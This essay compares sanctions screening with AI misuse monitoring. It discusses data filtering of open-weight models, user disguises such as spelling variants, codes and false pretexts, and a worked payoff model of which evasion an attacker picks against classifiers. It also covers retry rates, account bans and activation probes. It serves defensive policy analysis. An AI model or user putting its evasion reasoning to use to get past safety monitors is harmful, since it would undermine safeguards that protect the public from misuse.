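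People have many lawful reasons to use open-weight models, including privacy and cost, so downloading one is not a sign of misuse. The main drawback for an attacker has been weaker performance. AISI found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

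The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit how much its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro could help attackers. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it in October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) adds that Moonshot filtered both the training text and the environments in which the model practised tasks. The company wanted to keep the model's general programming skills without publishing weights that would push the limits of hacking capability.

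Filtering limits what the model can do, so its effect doesn't depend on how an attacker words a request or whose account they use. Moonshot tested the filtered model on finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent without filtering and 33 per cent for its predecessor. Filtering removed 9.5 points of the 57.5-point improvement over the predecessor, or about a sixth.

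Filtering made the model somewhat worse at hacking, but it was still far better than the previous model. Perhaps much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot chose to keep. Filtering also affects all users equally. A hospital's security team could apply for looser safeguards on a monitored model, but it can't apply for an ability the model lacks.

Users may be able to restore some of the ability by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new material. AISI tested data filtering on open models that work with proteins and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. That result concerns biology, so it is only indirect evidence about Kimi. A developer that discovers the problem after release can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

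### Whether displacement makes screening pointless

If evaders always find another route, screening might seem to achieve nothing except inconvenience for honest people. Whether it does depends on how many of them try another route and how many of those succeed:

Attempts prevented = attempts stopped × (1 − share who try another route × share of those who succeed)

Suppose a screen stops 60 people. If 80 per cent of them try another route and half of those succeed, 24 get through and the screen has still prevented 36 from doing so. It prevents nothing only if all 60 try again and succeed. There are few good estimates of how many people try again or how many of them succeed, so most of the evidence is about what the other routes cost.

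Sanctions enforcement has made Iran's oil trade more expensive but has not stopped it. Iran sells at a discount and uses less efficient routes, according to OFAC, and often transfers a single cargo between ships three to five times to hide its origin. Yet in April 2025 it was still exporting about 1.6 million barrels of crude a day and earning billions of dollars a year, so it could afford the added expense.

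Scrap sales are a weaker sign. USM's *More than half of tankers sent for scrapping are sanctioned vessels* reports, using figures from the shipping analysts Clarksons Research, that owners had sold 22 sanctioned tankers for scrap so far in 2026. Sanctions may have made these ships less profitable to run, but tankers in this trade tend to be old, and owners would have scrapped some of them anyway.

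People with fewer resources have more trouble changing methods. A sanctioned individual who wants an ordinary current account may have no trustworthy relative or lawyer to set up a company. Whoever holds the shares for him can keep the money or talk to investigators.

Similarly, someone who divides a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. An expert might manage this, but a novice, who has the most to gain from a model's help, is the least likely to. Blocking direct requests may therefore prevent much misuse by novices, even if it only slows a state weapons programme.

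The argument that evasion leaves traces is weaker for open-weight models. Satellites can still see a tanker with a stolen identification number, and it still has to enter a port. A user with five accounts leaves records with the developer. But someone who runs a model privately may leave no evidence until they act on its answers.

Monitoring the best closed models can still delay such a person until an open model catches up, which takes several months for hacking, according to AISI's figures. Security teams can use the stronger model during that time to find and repair software flaws. The same delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than installing a software patch.

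## Does the comparison hold?

Several authors have compared controls on financial crime with controls on AI misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes anti-money-laundering rules among the established systems that AI developers could learn from. One of its examples is a US rule requiring banks to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts to avoid the reports, so the government made such splitting a crime.

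Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, extend the comparison to AI tools that design proteins. They propose that a university or other research institution vouch for each user, that software check the designs, and that people review any use that doesn't fit the user's stated research. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that companies supplying the computing power for advanced AI check their customers' identities, as banks do. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, considers modeling AI monitoring on the US Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks keep records and report certain transactions. He warns that conversations with an AI can expose intimate thoughts in a way that bank records do not.

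These works are mainly about checking customers and watching their behaviour. The argument from disguised names to disguised text does not come from any of them. If its five premises hold, AI monitoring should develop much as sanctions screening has. Better text matching would catch simple disguises, wider matching would burden honest users, and the largest gains would come from information outside the disguised text.

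### 1. Both defenders judge a written form, not the thing itself

Sanctions screening and most AI monitoring both use text as indirect evidence. A bank compares spellings to judge whether a customer is a designated person, much as a developer uses monitors that mostly check words to judge whether an answer would help someone do harm.

One objection is that a name is only a label, whereas instructions for making a poison are dangerous in themselves, so a classifier that recognizes them directly detects what the developer cares about. This is true of some content, and it makes the developer's task easier than the bank's.

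Often, though, the danger depends on something the text doesn't contain. The same laboratory steps can lead to a blood-pressure drug or a poison, depending on who follows them. Even an expert may be unable to tell whether a protein design is dangerous, and Feldman and colleagues argue that no current method can reliably predict from a design whether the protein would be toxic or help cause disease. The premise therefore holds in both fields, though less completely for AI.

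### 2. Ordinary variation gives a disguise its cover

Innocent spelling variation hides sanctioned people, but a cipher has no such cover. Someone could reasonably object that this breaks the comparison.

But an AI user doesn't have to use a cipher. A false pretext in plain words blends in with ordinary requests, and sanctions evaders use pretexts too. In May 2026, OFAC (2026) announced a $275 million settlement with Adani Enterprises, an Indian company that had bought liquefied petroleum gas from a trader in Dubai. The trader claimed the gas came from Oman and Iraq, but it came from Iran. It wasn't odd for a Dubai trader to sell gas from nearby countries, but OFAC concluded that other warning signs should have alerted Adani.

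The premise survives, but it suggests that developers should worry more about plausible requests than about strange ones.

### 3. False positives limit how widely either can screen

An analyst at a bank has to spend time on each false alert, whereas an AI developer can automatically switch the flagged user to a weaker model. A developer can therefore wrongly flag far more people than a bank can. No bank could have imposed a block as broad as the one Anthropic placed on biology when it launched Fable 5.

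Developers also have gentler options that an innocent user might barely notice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes adding an instruction that guides the model's answer, or having another model rewrite the answer without the harmful part.

All this loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. Anthropic narrowed its biology block within two months and acknowledged many users' complaints that Fable's safeguards were too broad. A developer that blocks too much makes its product less useful to paying customers, whereas a bank that flags too much runs out of analysts. The developer can exceed its limit more easily for a few weeks, but probably not for years.

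### 4. The disguise must stay readable to its recipient

Disguising a request to an AI system works only if the model can interpret the request and the user can interpret the answer. This limits the choice of disguise and can make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4, for example, lost much of its accuracy on science questions when two disguises were used.

The premise barely applies to names, because a bank account works equally well under any spelling. The closest equivalent is that the customer needs documents that match the name on the account. This premise is the weakest part of the comparison, and the difference favours AI developers.

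### 5. Evaders learn from failures

Some evaders clearly learn. The operators of the tanker Macho Queen gave it a scrapped ship's identity within weeks of the US listing it. But many people get past screening without such effort, and no one has alleged that Ovsyannikov chose the spelling in his passport to fool a bank.

Computer security research gives another reason for doubt. Many academic attacks use a detector's internal calculations to find the change that will lower its score most. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever evaded detection this way. They consider the most practical attacks to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector.

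Evaders can still learn by trial and error without understanding the system. AI monitors may make this easier by notifying users of a block. WinBuzzer (2026) points out that Anthropic's visible fallback notices help researchers understand why an answer changed, but also help hostile users learn where the classifier intervenes. The premise is sound if it means that some evaders learn what works and pass it on, but it would be wrong to assume that most do.

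### How an evader chooses a disguise

These premises fit a simple model in which an evader compares the available disguises and picks the one with the highest payoff:

Payoff = (value of full success × share of value kept × chance of passing) − cost

If every payoff is negative, the evader gives up. In this invented example, an AI user wants an answer worth 100 to them.

| Choice | Share of value kept | Chance of passing | Cost | Payoff |
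|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 100% | 2% | 0 | 2 |
| Cheap spelling variant | 95% | 20% | 1 | 18 |
| Elaborate code | 40% | 60% | 15 | 9 |

The code is three times as likely to pass, but the spelling variant has twice the net benefit because it takes little effort and barely worsens the answer.

Suppose the developer normalises text before classifying it, and the spelling variant's chance of passing falls to 5 per cent. Its payoff drops to 3.75, so the user switches to the code. This is displacement, but the user's best payoff has halved, from 18 to 9. If the developer then adds an exchange classifier and the code's chance of passing falls to 30 per cent, the code's payoff drops to −3 and the user switches back to the spelling variant, at 3.75. Together, the two repairs remove about four fifths of the original payoff, although each disguise still sometimes works.

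*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) introduced the idea behind this model in work on spam filters. Its filter gives each feature of an email a weight and adds the weights, much as Fellegi and Sunter do with the fields of a record. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the spammer would gain. For instance, a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

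A filter can therefore deter evasion without making it impossible. Suppose an email scores 30 points above the threshold, and the most efficient change available removes 2 points for every £1 it costs. Getting the email through will cost at least £15, so a spammer who would gain only £10 has no reason to try.

Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works, so any change is certain either to pass or to fail. They acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice. The formula above uses a chance of passing instead, and it counts damage to the message separately from the other costs.

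### What later work changed

Researchers soon questioned the assumption of perfect knowledge. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek found efficient ways for an adversary to learn enough about a filter to defeat it, if the filter simply adds up weights. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which shares its main title with the 2004 paper, allows for a defender who is unsure what the adversary knows or wants, and suggests that the defender could learn this over repeated rounds.

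Dalvi and colleagues start with a filter whose designer has not considered spammers. *Strategic Classification* (2015) changes the order of events. The defender publishes a rule knowing that people will adapt to it, and tries to choose the one that will work best after they have. When the model places no restrictions on what it costs people to adapt, even finding a rule close to the best one is computationally intractable. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proposes replacing the assumption that people respond with perfect rationality with a more realistic account of their behavior.

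The most important change here is a penalty for being caught. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) counts both the failed attack and the future attacks that exposure prevents. Suppose the user in the example has one attempt and will lose an account worth 25 if it fails. At the original chances of passing, this lowers the average payoff by 20 for the spelling variant, to −2, and by 10 for the code, to −1. Both payoffs are now negative, so the user gives up even though the monitor has not improved.

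### A finite list and an open class of content

A sanctions list has a fixed number of entries at any one time. If banks miss a spelling, the government can add it. A misuse policy covers answers that nobody has written yet, so a developer has to rely on its classifier to generalise from examples.

DNA screening shows the limits of using a list to detect members of an open class. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, most leading DNA synthesis companies compare orders with lists of prohibited pathogen sequences. Their software flags near matches for people to review, much as a bank's analysts review similar names. Feldman and colleagues note that this comparison finds known pathogens but misses new designs, which may not resemble anything on the list.

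Sanctions also reach beyond lists, since they can cover an unlisted company through its owners. But someone could in principle record every company's owners, but not every harmful answer an AI system might give. Adding entries to a list one at a time should therefore help AI developers less than it has helped banks, and the ability to recognise new harmful material should matter more.

### What each defender can see

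Sanctions screening has never had a defence like activation probes, so AI developers may be able to do more about coded text than the history of sanctions screening suggests.

The advantage is smaller against false pretexts. Activations may show that an answer concerns a dangerous virus, but they can't show whether the user is really a vaccine researcher. Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing what users do with what they said they would do. Someone developing influenza vaccines has a good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but the same output would lead to a closer review if the user had signed up to study mitochondrial genomes. A bank does something similar when it asks why a small bakery has started receiving large payments from abroad. The method depends on the user having stated an honest, specific purpose.

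### How quickly an evader can try again

A sanctioned person needs identity documents for each new account and can't easily apply hundreds of times. AI users can try again in seconds and can automate their attempts. Going by the figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers of Anthropic's final classifier system averaged about two attempts a minute. They needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability.

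Fast retries help cheap disguises most. Suppose the user in the example can keep trying the spelling variant until it works, with the original 20 per cent chance per attempt. This takes five attempts on average and costs 5, for a payoff of 90. If the elaborate code costs something only to design, the user pays once and can reuse it until it works, for a payoff of 25.

These figures assume that attempts are independent and failures have no consequences. If the user loses an account worth 25 with each failure, the spelling variant fails four times on average before it works, and its payoff falls to −10. The code fails less often and still has a payoff of about 8. Banning accounts can therefore stop careless users, but patient ones still have a reason to design something better.

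Rapid attempts also leave evidence. A user who sends hundreds of blocked requests is much easier to notice than one who sends a single request that succeeds. A bank, by contrast, may see only one application from a sanctioned customer and have nothing to compare it with.

### Liability and incentives

Strict liability gives banks a strong reason to look for disguised names, although regulators apply it with discretion. When Britain adopted the rule, OFSI's director wrote in *New enforcement powers* (Thomson, 2022) that the agency would not impose a penalty for every breach and could instead publish the details. OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) includes private warning letters among the possible responses to a violation.

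AI developers' duties are newer and lighter. In March 2025 de Mello Barreto found that US law let AI providers report urgent threats to the authorities but did not clearly require them to. He also warned that if companies have to report only the misuse they discover, some might choose not to look. Strict liability gives banks a reason to look, because they are responsible even for what they miss.

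The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a single failure can still be expensive for a developer. Losing its best public model for 19 days must have cost Anthropic far more than Bank of Scotland's £160,000 penalty. But banks can read in advance how OFSI and OFAC assess a breach and what will reduce the penalty, while Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A company can't easily choose a sensible threshold if it doesn't know which failures will lead to a suspension.

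Regulation, rather than any natural tendency of defenders to catch up, may therefore explain part of the improvement in banks' screening. If so, AI monitoring could improve more slowly where developers face no comparable pressure. Heavy but unpredictable pressure could instead lead developers to block too much, because they cannot tell how much is enough.

### What a defender can undo

A bank that discovers a mistake can sometimes limit the damage. Ovsyannikov spent very little of the money he received, so the bank should still have had access to most of it. OFAC notes that victims of ransomware, software that locks a computer until its owner pays, can sometimes recover part of the payment if they report it quickly. But money sent to an uncooperative country may never be recovered.

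Late detection is a poorer substitute for prevention in AI than in banking, because a developer can close a user's account but cannot take back an answer the user has read. It is still useful, since turning information into a weapon usually takes time, during which the developer can warn the authorities.

Financial controls may be better at producing intelligence than at preventing crime. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) cites Nazzari and Reuter, who found little evidence that massive spending has made money laundering harder or more expensive and concluded that the system mainly produces intelligence. Money laundering is a broader problem than evading a sanctions list, so the finding does not show that name screening fails. But it is a good reason not to expect a copy of the whole system to prevent AI misuse. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer should put more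 effort into checks that act before the user has a complete answer.

### Five predictions

The premises that survive, together with the differences, lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

1. **Added context will help more than better text matching.** A monitor will gain more from reading the whole exchange and the account's history than from recognising more spellings and encodings. The exchange classifier's results point this way, though on few cases. Against this, simple text cleaning closed about half the detection gap in Allen and Hatfield's test, but nobody there was trying to evade the screen. The prediction would fail if skilled attackers, given equal time, found a monitor with better text matching at least as hard to beat as one with more context, when both blocked the same share of harmless requests.

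2. **Cheap disguises will outnumber elaborate ones.** Most disguised misuse in live traffic will use small changes or reusable techniques, because these cost little and preserve the answer. A representative sample of confirmed cases could refute this if most of them used codes that someone had designed for a single task. The sample would need to include cases that developers found by other means, such as police investigations, since monitors may miss the best codes.

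3. **Reading activations will help more with codes than with pretexts.** The model has to decode a substitute word, but it doesn't have to discover who the user is. Researchers could put the same harmful tasks into code and into plausible professional language, then add a probe to an existing monitor. If detection improved as much for the professional requests as for the coded ones, the prediction would be wrong.

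4. **Professionals will gain more from verification than from better classifiers.** Retraining will keep reducing false blocks on everyday questions, but virologists and security testers will need some way to establish who they are. A classifier that knew nothing about its users would refute this if it cut professionals' false blocks as much as verification did, without missing more harmful requests.

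5. **Shared lists of banned users will bring back the name-matching problem.** Feldman and colleagues want the companies that host biological AI tools to share such lists, so that someone banned by one cannot simply move to another. Once they do, some banned users will return under another spelling, a new company or a colleague's name. Institutions that know their researchers personally should catch some of them. An audit that used strong identifiers and ownership records, and found almost no banned users among the accounts that had passed the list check, would count against the prediction.
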